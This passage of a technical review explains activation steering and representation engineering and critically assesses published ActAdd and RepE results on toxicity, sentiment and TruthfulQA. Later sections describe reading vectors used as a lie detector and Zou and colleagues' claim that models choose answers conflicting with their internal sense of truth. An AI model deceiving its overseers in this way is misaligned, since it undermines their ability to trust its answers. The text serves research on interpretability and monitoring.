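# Activation steering as a means of control and as a test of what a model can report about itself

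## What activation steering is and how it works

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs by adding a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal state. The model then continues from the altered state. Developers usually change how a model writes by rewording the prompt or by training the model further, which changes its weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. Steering leaves both the prompt and the weights unchanged. Researchers first used it to control what models write, for example to make the text less toxic. Since late 2025 they have also used it to test whether a model can tell that its internal state has been changed.

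### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that take in text and predict how it continues. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a numbered place in the sequence, called its token position. The model starts by looking up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token.

These vectors then pass through a stack of layers: 12 in a small version of GPT-2, 96 in GPT-3. A layer does two things. Its attention part moves information between positions, so that the vector for "bank" can take on something from the word "river" earlier in the sentence. Its feed-forward part then processes each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes a result and adds it on:

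vector leaving the layer = vector entering the layer + attention result + feed-forward result

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Each layer reads from the stream by taking weighted sums of its numbers and writes to it by addition, while the stream itself does no calculation. What a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

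Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular text. In work on steering, "the activation" at a given layer and position usually means the residual stream vector there. This vector has 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL and can have tens of thousands in large models. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

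Each layer of the model adds its output to a running total, which later layers take as input. An experimenter can add a vector to this total at a middle layer in the same way, and no label marks where the vector came from.

### Adding a vector

The basic operation fits on one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, v is the steering vector, and α is the injection strength, a single number. The later layers receive h′ in place of h and process it as usual.

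The vector v most often comes from a contrast pair, two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Love" and "Hate". The experimenter runs the model on both, records the activations at the same layer, and subtracts one set from the other to cancel out whatever the prompts have in common.

Suppose a model's residual stream has only three numbers, and "Love" produces the activation (3, 1, 0) while "Hate" produces (−1, 1, 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives v = (4, 0, 0). The 1 in the second place, which might encode that the input is a single capitalised word, cancels. The model then processes an unrelated sentence and reaches the state (0, 2, 1). At strength 0.5, the experimenter adds half of v, or (2, 0, 0), and the state becomes (2, 2, 1).

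A later layer that reads only the first coordinate gets 0 without steering and 2 with it. If this layer raises the probability of affectionate words in proportion to that number, steering makes those words more likely, although nothing in the sentence suggested them. A layer that reads only the second coordinate gets 2 either way, so its behavior doesn't change. But a layer that reads the sum of the first two coordinates gets 4 instead of 2, and if that sum represents something other than love, steering changes that too.

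A single pair gives a noisy vector, so many experimenters average over groups of texts. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) had a model write 500 texts that express a concept and compared them with 500 that either express its opposite or have no set topic. Their steering vector was the difference between the two sets' average activations. A steering vector works on new prompts without further preparation, but its effect varies from prompt to prompt because it depends on the activations the vector is added to and on what the remaining layers compute from the result (*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, 2026).

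The choice of layer determines how much processing happens before the vector is added and how much happens after. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, tested the effect of this choice on the 12-layer GPT-2. They searched for vectors that would make the model produce a given sentence, and scored the match out of 100. Vectors added at layer 6 or 7 scored 100, compared with 34 at the very bottom, where the stream holds only the looked-up token vectors, and 7 just before the output. They suspect that the bottom of the network carries only low-level information about words, while too little computation remains at the top. Later studies mostly also find that steering works best in the middle layers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of six behaviours, including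 refusal and flattery, in which steering a 28-layer model worked best at layer 15.

The experimenter also chooses which token positions to steer. According to *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), most methods either steer one position, such as the last token of the prompt, or apply the same strength at every position they steer. Steering more positions strengthens the effect but degrades the text. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which steered a small Gemma model away from toxic text, repetition and disfluency both rose steadily with the share of positions steered.

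### The linear representation hypothesis

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) note in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* that adding values to roughly chosen memory locations would break most computer programs. They use the linear representation hypothesis to explain why a transformer is different. Under this hypothesis, a network represents features of its input as directions in the space of activations. If "affection" is a direction, then moving the state along it strengthens that feature, whatever else the state contains. Subtracting the activations of a contrast pair is one way to find the direction, and α sets how far to move.

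The hypothesis has a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, and a weak version, in which some are. The strong version is false. Lee and colleagues describe how language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which suits a repeating sequence but leaves no single direction that means "later in the week". The weak version has plenty of support, but it is so loose that hardly any finding could refute it. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and set of texts. One of their examples is a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are classifiers that use only weighted sums of the activations, were just 62 to 75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The direction tracked whose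 piece it was, not its colour, which a human observer would have tried first. Contrast pairs carry the same risk, because the experimenter picks the contrast and the model may use a different distinction.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that later layers use it. Steering tests this directly. If adding the vector changes the output in the expected way, some later part of the model responds to that direction. Turner and colleagues count this as stronger evidence for the hypothesis than probing, at least for the prompts they tried. It does not prove that the model relies on the same direction without steering.

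Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the directions that represent these features cannot all be at right angles to one another. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, warn that steering along one direction may therefore disturb other concepts and lower the overall quality of the text, and that steering along several directions at once may make the effects amplify or cancel each other.

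### Forerunners

The idea of doing arithmetic on meanings is older than the transformer. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) describes word vectors in which "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" gives a vector closest to "Queen". Such arithmetic worked less consistently than this famous example suggests. Lee and colleagues note that one widely used set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

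*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea of a push to the activations inside a text generator. It paired GPT-2 with a small classifier that recognises a topic or a sentiment. Before each new token, the method calculated which change to the stored activations would make the classifier more confident, and made that change in several small steps. Given the opening "The potato" and the negative setting, the model produced a passage calling the potato a pretty bad idea. A strength setting controlled the size of the push, and setting it to zero restored the original model. The method calculated a new change for every token instead of using a fixed vector.

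Subramani and colleagues used fixed vectors. They left GPT-2's weights untouched and found a vector for each target sentence by gradient descent, a process of repeated small corrections. They then averaged the vectors of 100 positive restaurant reviews and of 100 negative ones, subtracted one average from the other, and used the difference to turn praise into complaint or the reverse. In 2023, Turner and colleagues dropped the compute-intensive search and took the difference directly from the model's own activations.

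### Too weak and too strong

Subramani and colleagues' reviews also illustrate the difficulty of choosing α. Starting from "the taste is excellent!", they added the vector for negative sentiment. At strengths 0.5 and 1.0, the sentence did not change. At 1.5, it became "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter". At 2.0, it became "the taste is unpleasant."

The three-number model helps to explain both failures. Before a layer reads the residual stream, a normalisation step rescales it, roughly by dividing the vector by its length. What the layer receives is therefore the proportions among the numbers. For the state (0, 2, 1) and the vector (4, 0, 0), they come out as follows:

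| Strength α | Steered state | After rescaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 0.89, 0.45) |
| 0.01 | (0.04, 2, 1) | (0.02, 0.89, 0.45) |
| 0.5 | (2, 2, 1) | (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) |
| 10 | (40, 2, 1) | (1.00, 0.05, 0.02) |

At strength 0.01, the later layers receive almost the same input as they would without steering. The probabilities for the next token shift slightly, but the most likely token usually stays the same, and so does the text. At strength 10, the second and third numbers, which hold everything the model had computed about the sentence, have nearly vanished, so the model predicts from the steering vector and hardly at all from the prompt.

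Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that real transformers behave this way in the limit: as α grows, the output probabilities settle on values that depend on v alone. A few tokens then take most of the probability at every step, which is why over-steered text repeats itself. They also studied intermediate strengths, first in a simplified model and then in experiments on eleven language models. As α rises, most words related to the target concept become more likely, peak, and then lose probability to the few tokens that dominate at the end. In the simplified model, unrelated words peak earlier, which leaves a range of strengths where concept words are still becoming more likely and a few tokens don't yet dominate. Even in that range, steering makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Near zero, the added error grows with the square of α, so doubling a small α roughly quadruples it.

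Experiments on whole responses show the same rise and fall. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, produced 1.42 million steered responses from three small models, covering 150 concepts, and had an AI judge sort them into under-steered, successful and over-steered. For example, when a model was steered towards using emojis and asked what machine learning is, the under-steered response was a plain definition, the successful one was a definition with an emoji, and the over-steered one broke down into a row of emojis. As steering strength increased, the share of under-steered responses always fell, the share of over-steered responses always rose, and the share of successful ones rose and then fell. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a similar curve for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, while coherence kept declining as strength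 increased.

The range of usable steering strengths can be narrow. *Model vs. User* (2026) steered models toward opposing human values. In one condition, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 90.3 for coherence at strength 3 and 11.6 at strength 5. At strength 4, it scored 91.0 when steered toward one value of a pair and 28.5 when steered toward the opposite value, so no single strength was right even for one model and one pair of values.

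Strengths also don't carry over from one study to another, because the same α has a stronger effect if the vector is longer or the residual stream is smaller. Fan and colleagues compared vectors from averaged differences with vectors from a trained classifier, and on two of their three models the classifier's vectors needed about 20 times the strength for a similar effect. Some researchers therefore state the length of the added vector as a fraction of the length of the residual stream. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers prose between calm and storm, tested fractions from 0.05 to 0.5 and found that strong steering in the middle layers was most effective but also made the text less coherent. The worked example used a fraction of about 0.9, well above that range.

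### Two things to measure

After adding the vector, the experimenter chooses what to score. In the original use, this is the text the model writes. Turner and colleagues added vectors to change the text's topic, sentiment and toxicity, and Zou and colleagues' representation engineering both measures and alters concepts such as honesty. Steering succeeds if the text moves in the intended direction and still makes sense.

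In the newer use, the experimenter scores what the model says about its own state. Lindsey (2026) calls this concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He adds the vector of a known concept, asks the model whether it notices an injected thought, and checks the answer against what he did. The formula is the same as in the original use, but steering's direct effect on the model's words, which counts as success there, makes the answers harder to interpret here. A model steered toward love is likely to write "love" whatever the question, so the word alone cannot show that the model has noticed anything.

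## Turner and colleagues: adding a vector to change what a model writes

Activation addition (ActAdd) computes its steering vector from a single contrast pair, often just two words. Turner and colleagues introduced it in online posts in 2023, with examples from GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model OpenAI released in 2019. In a follow-up post, *ActAdd: Steering Language Models without Optimization*, they announced a full paper with "a few systematic tests". They later extended the paper to LLaMA-3, which Meta released in 2024, and changed its title from *Activation Addition* to *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. All the models they used are now several generations old, so the scores below are of historical interest.

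### The algorithm

The user chooses a contrast pair, such as "Anger" and "Calm", and a prompt for the model to continue, such as "I think you're". The procedure has six steps:

1. Pad the shorter contrast prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens. GPT-2 splits "Anger" into "Ang" and "er", and "Calm" into "Cal" and "m", so this pair needs no padding.
2. Run the model on each contrast prompt and record the residual stream at layer l, at every token position.
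3. Subtract the "Calm" activations from the "Anger" activations, position by position. GPT-2 starts every text with the same marker, so the difference there is zero. Two vectors remain, one for each word piece.
4. Multiply both vectors by the injection strength c. Typical values run from 3 to 15.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt as far as layer l and add the scaled vectors at the front, the first at "I" and the second at "think".
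6. Let the remaining layers finish, and generate text as usual.

Turner and colleagues did not add the vector to the last positions of the user's prompt. The change reaches those positions in later layers, when attention moves information forward from the steered positions. They found that steering later positions had a stronger effect, but that changing the last one reliably broke the syntax, perhaps because attention could not then blend the change in.

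At strength 1, the anger vector is about as long as the residual stream vector it is added to, and Turner and colleagues used a strength of 10. After normalisation, roughly 90% of the next layer's input at the positions where it is added therefore comes from the steering vector. The text probably stays readable partly because ActAdd adds the vector only at the first few positions of the prompt.

Turner and colleagues also added random vectors of the same length as the anger vector at strength 1, to check that a vector's direction matters as well as its length. The random vectors barely changed the character of the completions, even though they changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did.

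### Examples and failures

Without steering, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with an insult. Steered with the vector from "Love" minus "Hate", it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Another vector came from "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Steered with this vector, the model continued "I went up to my friend and said" with text about an episode of a show called "Wedding Season".

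Both prompts in the second pair mention weddings, so subtracting one prompt's words from the other's would cancel the topic. Turner and colleagues conclude that the vector captures something more abstract than individual tokens, closer to a preference for the topic. A vector could also override a fact. After they added "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" minus "The Eiffel Tower is in France", the model wrote that people who want to see the tower flock to the Vatican.

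They also published failures. The weddings vector at strength 100 produced broken sentences. "Love" without "Hate" left the model as hostile as before, but they tried it at a different layer and a lower strength than the successful pair, so the missing "Hate" may not be the reason. A vector meant to make the model shout after every mention of a goose produced gibberish, which suggests that ActAdd can push a model toward a subject but can't give it a conditional instruction. On a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, the love vector worked again, but the anger and Eiffel Tower vectors did not.

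### The weddings experiments

Most of the detailed tests used one vector in GPT-2-XL, "weddings" minus a blank space. They measured whether adding the vector made the model more likely to write about weddings and whether it changed anything else.

The first test measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Turner and colleagues took 300,000 web documents, half of which contained at least one of nine wedding words, and compared the model's predictions with and without the vector added at layer 16 with strength 1. The more wedding words a document contained, the more steering improved the predictions. In a related comparison, steering lowered perplexity by 12.5% on sentences about weddings and by 0.6% on unrelated sentences.

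They then checked which tokens accounted for the change. "Bride" became about five times as probable on average and "wedding" nearly three times, while the largest fall was about 30%, for the token "Image". Two of the tokens that gained most, "OG" and "08", have nothing to do with weddings. Turner and colleagues suspect that superposition makes these two tokens' directions overlap with the wedding direction.

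Those two tests scored the model's predictions of text that people had written. To test generated text, Turner and colleagues gave the model the opening "I went up to my friend and said" and produced 200 completions for each of the 48 layers where they could add the vector. Steering worked at the first layer, improved up to layer 6 and then weakened. At layer 6, over 90% of completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering.

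This is the most striking number in the paper, but it comes from favourable conditions. Turner and colleagues chose the opening because it gave the model a chance to bring up weddings. They also sampled only from the most probable tokens that together held 30% of the probability. This makes completions resemble one another, so 200 of them provide less evidence than 200 independent trials.

Their test of other topics gave smaller effects. They steered the model toward various single-word topics at strength 2, starting from "Did you know that", and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each completion was on topic. Steering raised the on-topic share by roughly 5 to 20 percentage points for every topic except art, where it had little effect. The two tests use different prompts and scoring, so the gap between their results has several possible causes. Still, a user clearly should not have expected 90% from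 a new topic.

To check for side effects, Turner and colleagues tested the model on ConceptNet, a set of nearly 30,000 incomplete sentences about everyday facts, such as "A salad spinner is used to remove" (the right answer is "water"). They counted how often the right word was among the model's top guesses, with and without the weddings vector. The difference was negligible however many guesses they allowed, which shows that this one vector did not damage the model's recall of simple facts. The weddings vector ran at strength 1 in the perplexity tests, well below the usual 3 to 15, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of the stronger steering in the examples.

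### Toxicity and sentiment

To test the effect on toxicity, Turner and colleagues drew 1,000 openings at random from RealToxicityPrompts, a large collection of sentence beginnings that language models often continue with abusive text. Two models, Meta's 6.7-billion-parameter OPT and the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3, continued them with and without the "Love" minus "Hate" vector. Perspective API, an automatic rater from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. Disfluency is the continuation's perplexity according to a GPT-3 model. Lower is better in both columns.

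They took most of the results for rival methods from *PREADD* (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023). The PREADD method also works by contrast, but it adjusts the model's output. Before each token, the model runs once on the plain prompt and once with a prefix that encourages toxic text. PREADD then subtracts the difference in log-probabilities, which makes the tokens the prefix favoured less likely. The "S" version always uses the same prefix, while the "D" version uses a toxic sentence similar to the prompt. FUDGE, another rival, adjusts the probabilities with a small trained classifier.

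| Method | Toxicity | Disfluency | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 0.134 | 8.9 | new |
| OPT with ActAdd | 0.112 | 13.8 | new |
| LLaMA-3, unsteered | 0.114 | 6.3 | new |
| LLaMA-3 with ActAdd | 0.108 | 6.7 | new |
| OPT with a prompt against toxicity | 0.200 | 54.3 | reused |
| OPT with FUDGE | 0.128 | 22.1 | reused |
| OPT with PREADD-S | 0.134 | 51.7 | reused |
| OPT with PREADD-D | 0.122 | 56.6 | reused |

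Steering cut OPT's toxicity by about 16% but raised its disfluency by 55%. Relevance, a score of how similar the continuations were to their prompts, fell from 0.369 to 0.329. Steering the newer LLaMA-3 cut toxicity by only about 5%, with smaller losses of fluency and relevance. Switching from OPT to LLaMA-3 without steering reduced toxicity by almost as much as steering OPT did.

The sentiment test used the openings of 1,000 IMDb film reviews. The model had to continue a negative review positively, or a positive one negatively, and a classifier called SiEBERT determined whether it had succeeded.

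| Method | Negative to positive: success | Disfluency | Positive to negative: success | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 0.445 | 9.4 | 0.175 | 9.0 |
| OPT with ActAdd | 0.564 | 21.0 | 0.432 | 24.2 |
| LLaMA-3, unsteered | 0.417 | 6.1 | 0.138 | 5.8 |
| LLaMA-3 with ActAdd | 0.669 | 15.2 | 0.268 | 8.6 |
| OPT with a sentiment prompt | 0.365 | 50.9 | 0.307 | 53.5 |
| OPT with FUDGE | 0.551 | 22.7 | 0.532 | 25.1 |
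| OPT with PREADD-S | 0.624 | 67.1 | 0.631 | 68.4 |

ActAdd steered both models toward both positive and negative reviews. The effect was weakest when steering LLaMA-3 toward negative reviews, and Turner and colleagues suggest that the model's post-training made it harder to steer that way. Disfluency rose by half in one of the four cases and more than doubled in the other three.

### Was it the state of the art?

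Turner and colleagues claim the best published results on reducing toxicity and on turning negative reviews positive. Their tables don't support the claim, because the new results and the reused ones come from different experimental set-ups.

The clearest sign is a row that Turner and colleagues left out, in which Pei and colleagues measured unsteered OPT on 1,000 random openings from the same collection. They got a toxicity of 0.152 and a disfluency of 49.9, where Turner and colleagues got 0.134 and 8.9. Pei and colleagues sampled from the model's full range of tokens, including very unlikely ones, which makes the text less fluent. FUDGE's disfluency was low because it sampled only from the 100 most probable tokens. ActAdd's toxicity was 0.112 and PREADD-D's was 0.122, a smaller difference than the one between the two toxicity measurements of unsteered OPT.

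Comparing each method with its own unsteered baseline changes the ranking. PREADD-D cut toxicity by 20% and raised disfluency by 13%, while ActAdd cut toxicity by 16% and raised disfluency by 55%. The disfluency comparison is not quite fair to ActAdd, because the rougher sampling in Pei and colleagues' experiment can hide damage that would stand out in smoother text. In the sentiment test, PREADD raised disfluency by about a third over the unsteered model in Pei and colleagues' experiment. Turner and colleagues state that PREADD makes fluency seven times worse in that test, but they divided its disfluency by the score of their own, smoother OPT runs.

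In the sentiment test, the winning score of 0.669 belongs to ActAdd on LLaMA-3, while the rivals ran on the older OPT. With OPT underneath both, PREADD leads by 0.624 to 0.564. The starting points differ even more than they did for toxicity: Pei and colleagues used another classifier, which counted only 14% of unsteered OPT's continuations of negative reviews as positive, against 45% for SiEBERT. PREADD therefore climbed 48 percentage points and ActAdd 12. (An appendix by Turner and colleagues puts ActAdd's gain on OPT at 21 points, which doesn't match their own table.)

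Two methods beat ActAdd in Turner and colleagues' table, but they write that only one does and that its text is much less fluent. The other, FUDGE, succeeded 53% of the time against ActAdd's 43%, with almost the same disfluency, though its continuations were less relevant to the prompts.

Turner and colleagues also left out a method with a reported toxicity of 0.043 because they could not reproduce the result and considered its disfluency of 54.6 too high for practical use. The first reason is fair, but the second would also have excluded PREADD-D, which has a disfluency of 56.6. The significance tests don't support the ranking either, because they treat a rival's published score as a fixed number and ignore differences in sampling and scoring. A copying error in the table puts ActAdd at a disadvantage by giving PREADD-D a relevance of 0.326, where Pei and colleagues report 0.284.

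The comparisons within the new runs are sound because the steered and unsteered models differ only in the added vector. They show that ActAdd shifts toxicity a little and sentiment somewhat more, but makes the text less fluent.

Other groups have since tried the love vector against toxicity, with mixed results. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) had the small version of GPT-2 continue the first halves of toxic comments, and found that ActAdd made the continuations less toxic. A vector computed from a set of loving texts, minus the model's average activation on ordinary text, worked better.

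Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) found in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* that ActAdd had almost no effect on newer models. On 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, the share of continuations that a classifier rated toxic fell from 4.17% to 3.96% on Google's Gemma2-2B and from 5.80% to 5.57% on LLaMA-3-8B. When a language model judged the continuations instead, ActAdd brought no improvement. Nguyen and colleagues were presenting their own method, which performed best. But their test could also detect a large effect from an established method, since contrastive activation addition, which averages over many contrast pairs, cut the classifier's figures by about 70%.

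### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Turner and colleagues ran two tests of whether ActAdd is just an indirect way of adding a word to the prompt. First, they took the raw token vectors for "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added the difference at layer 20. The completions were hardly angrier than usual. Second, they used activations from just before layer 2, which did better but gave inconsistent results, with insults in some samples and compliments in others. The full vector, taken at layer 20, worked best. Much of ActAdd's effect therefore depends on what the layers compute from the words.

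Second, they put the word "weddings" in front of each sentence and measured perplexity again:

| Sentences | Perplexity ratio with ActAdd | Perplexity ratio with "weddings" in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| About weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Unrelated | 0.994 | 1.132 |

The extra word improved predictions of wedding sentences almost as much as the vector did, but it made predictions of unrelated text 13% worse, so steering and inserting a token are evidently different operations. This comparison doesn't show whether steering beats a good prompt, because adding a single word is not a realistic way to ask for wedding stories. The prompting rows in the toxicity and sentiment tables have a similar weakness. OPT was not trained to follow instructions, and Pei and colleagues found that telling it not to be toxic raised its toxicity from 0.152 to 0.200.

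Turner and colleagues also list practical advantages over prompting. A user can adjust the vector's strength continuously, while a word is either in the prompt or not. The vector takes up no room in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once. They also hypothesize that steering may control properties that no prompt can.

Turner and colleagues prefer ActAdd to fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights by further training, mainly because it takes fewer resources. ActAdd needs no labelled examples or training hardware, and they found most of their contrast pairs within minutes. The percentage increase in running time shrank as models grew from 124 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Since the weights stay the same, a user can switch steering off at any moment, and anything researchers have learned about the weights still applies. These are good reasons to try steering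 first, but they don't show that it controls a model as well as fine-tuning does, since none of the experiments includes a model fine-tuned for the same task.

### What the authors infer, and the limits they state

Turner and colleagues infer from the love vector's effect that later layers use its direction, and that this direction keeps roughly the same meaning across a broad class of inputs. Adding random vectors left the character of the text almost unchanged, which supports the first inference. Fewer tests support the second.

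Turner and colleagues also tried adding only the first part of the weddings vector, leaving the remaining numbers in the residual stream unchanged. The completions generally contained more wedding words when they added more of the vector. But for one of six prompts, adding the first 1,120 of the 1,600 numbers produced more wedding words than adding all of them, and they can't fully explain why. They also speculate that steering changes which goals are active in the model. Their experiments don't test this, and an increase in the probability of certain words is enough to explain the results.

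They acknowledge that ActAdd is harder to use than a prompt because a user has to search for a contrast pair, a layer and a strength, although settings often carry over between similar tasks in the same model. The love vector worked best at layer 6, while a vector for conspiracy theories needed layer 23. They could not say when a large strength would start to damage the model. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which companies that sell the use of their models don't normally give to customers.

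Turner and colleagues did not test the effect on reasoning, because GPT-2-XL reasoned too poorly for the results to be informative. LLaMA-3 would have been a better subject, but they used it only for toxicity and sentiment. Zou and colleagues tried a variant of ActAdd on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. They looked for more dependable directions by using many stimuli instead of a single pair.

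## Zou and colleagues: representation engineering for reading and controlling a model

Representation engineering (RepE) is a programme for finding the concepts a neural network represents and using them to change its behaviour. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the programme in *Representation Engineering* and divided it into reading and control. Reading looks for a direction in the activations that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. Control changes the activations along that direction. Most of their experiments used LLaMA-2-Chat, a family of chat models that Meta released in 2023, or Vicuna, a chat model built on an earlier Meta model. Both are long out of date, so the scores below don't show how current models would perform.

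### Studying a network from the top down

Mechanistic interpretability, the dominant approach when Zou and colleagues wrote, works from the bottom up. Researchers look for circuits, small groups of connected neurons that carry out one task, and hope to explain the whole network by combining them. In RepE, researchers start with a high-level concept and look for the pattern of activity across a whole layer that accompanies it, without determining which neurons produce the pattern. Zou and colleagues compare this difference to a divide in neuroscience between researchers who explain thought through connections between neurons and those who explain it through the activity of large populations of neurons.

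Zou and colleagues argue that finding a circuit takes a great deal of manual work, and that researchers have done it only for narrow tasks. They also doubt that circuits can ever fully explain a network, because some networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers. Bartoszcze and colleagues add that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, a problem that using a direction across many neurons can reduce.

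The practical argument is the stronger one. A network that survives the loss of a layer must have some redundancy, but a circuit can contain backup parts too. The top-down approach is also limited, because finding a direction that predicts honesty does not explain how the network computes it. Zou and colleagues accept that the field needs both kinds of research.

### Linear Artificial Tomography

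Their reading method, Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), takes its name from brain scanning and has three steps.

The experimenter first designs a stimulus and a task. To find a concept such as truthfulness, the experimenter shows the model a question with an answer, asks it to consider the amount of truthfulness in the answer, and ends the prompt with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". Zou and colleagues use the term "function" for something the model does, such as lying. To find a function, the experimenter presents the same statement under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other a dishonest person. The wording of the prompt can affect the result. When Zou and colleagues looked for a direction for utility, meaning how good a situation is for the person in it, accuracy dropped sharply if they showed the model the situations without asking about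 utility.

Next, the experimenter records activations. For a concept, LAT uses the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to state the amount. For a function, it uses every token of the response, because the model has to stay honest or dishonest throughout.

Finally, the experimenter fits a linear model. Zou and colleagues group the stimuli into pairs, usually between 5 and 128 of them, subtract one activation in each pair from the other, and scale the differences to equal length. They then apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. This direction is the reading vector v. To score a new text x, they take the dot product of its activation with v:

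score(x) = Rep(M, x)ᵀv

Rep(M, x) is the activation of model M at the chosen layer and token. The dot product multiplies this activation and v number by number and adds the results to give a score, where a higher score means more of the concept. If the activation is (3, 1, 2) and v is (0.8, 0.6, 0), the score is 2.4 + 0.6 + 0 = 3.

PCA can miss a concept that differs by the same amount in every pair. Suppose four pairs of honest and dishonest texts give the differences (4, 1, 0), (4, −1, 0), (4, 1, 0) and (4, −1, 0). The first coordinate separates honest from dishonest, but PCA subtracts the average before measuring variation, so the constant 4 disappears and PCA picks the second coordinate. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) makes the related objection that if every pair differs by exactly the same vector, averaging the differences recovers it, while PCA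 may not. For functions, Zou and colleagues reverse every other difference. The list then becomes (4, 1, 0), (−4, 1, 0), (4, 1, 0) and (−4, 1, 0), and the first coordinate varies most. For concepts, they usually pair stimuli at random, which also mixes the signs.

Zou and colleagues describe LAT as unsupervised because PCA finds the direction without labels, but the full procedure does use some. PCA fits v and −v equally well, so they used a few labelled examples to decide which of the two means "more truthful" and to choose the best layer. PCA can also pick out an accidental feature instead of the intended concept. In a small fraction of runs, accuracy fell well below the average because the stimuli shared some superficial feature.

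### Reading truthfulness and lies

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. In one multiple-choice version, each question has one correct answer and several wrong ones. The standard score is how often the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than any wrong one. Zou and colleagues compared this with asking the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words, and with choosing the answer that has the highest LAT score. They ran LAT with three sets of stimuli.

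| LLaMA-2-Chat model | Standard accuracy (%) | Model's own ratings (%) | LAT (%), range over three stimulus sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0–58.9 |
| 13B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6–54.2 |
| 70B | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9–69.8 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that the models have a consistent internal concept of truth, and the similar results from three unrelated sets of stimuli support this. They also conclude that the low standard scores come largely from dishonesty, because the models choose answers that conflict with what LAT finds inside them. The table gives less support to this second conclusion. The standard score measures how probable a text is, and popular misconceptions are probable text. The 70B model's accuracy also nearly doubled when Zou and colleagues asked it for ratings, so it could give much of the information when asked.

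Alex Turner, who also led the work on ActAdd, showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice test without seeing the questions. The tree needs to see all the options side by side, for instance to pick the odd one out. In *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, the benchmark's creators point out that the original scoring considers each answer's probability separately. Zou and colleagues scored answers that way, so the shortcut probably does not explain their results.

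They also built a lie detector from a reading vector for honesty. On held-out examples, the vector distinguished instructed honesty from instructed dishonesty with over 90% accuracy. At each token, the detector adds up the honesty scores from the middle 20 layers and reverses the sign. It responded to deliberate falsehoods and hallucinations, but also to passages in which the model discussed the consequences of lying. A similar indicator for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. Both indicators apparently respond to the topic of wrongdoing as well as to wrongdoing itself. Zou and colleagues illustrate the detector with examples and leave a full evaluation to later research.

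### Three controllers

Zou and colleagues use the term "controller" for anything they use to change the activations. The simplest controller is the reading vector, multiplied by a strength and added to the activations at one or more layers. It takes almost no extra compute, but it shifts the activations in the same direction and by the same amount for every input.

A contrast vector depends on the input. The model processes the user's text under two opposing prompts, such as "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and the difference between the two activations becomes the steering vector for that text. Zou and colleagues steer several layers this way. Because a change at one layer alters the activations in later layers, they start with the earliest layer and change it before computing the vector for the next. The repeated runs require a lot of computation.

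Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA) moves the extra computation for steering from use to training. It trains small additions to the model's weights, called adapters, until the model produces roughly the activations that steering would have given it. Each adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. Zou and colleagues used adapters of rank 8, which for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 17 million.

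For each training text x, LoRRA computes a target activation at every chosen layer l:

target = R(M, l, x) + αvᶜ + βvʳ

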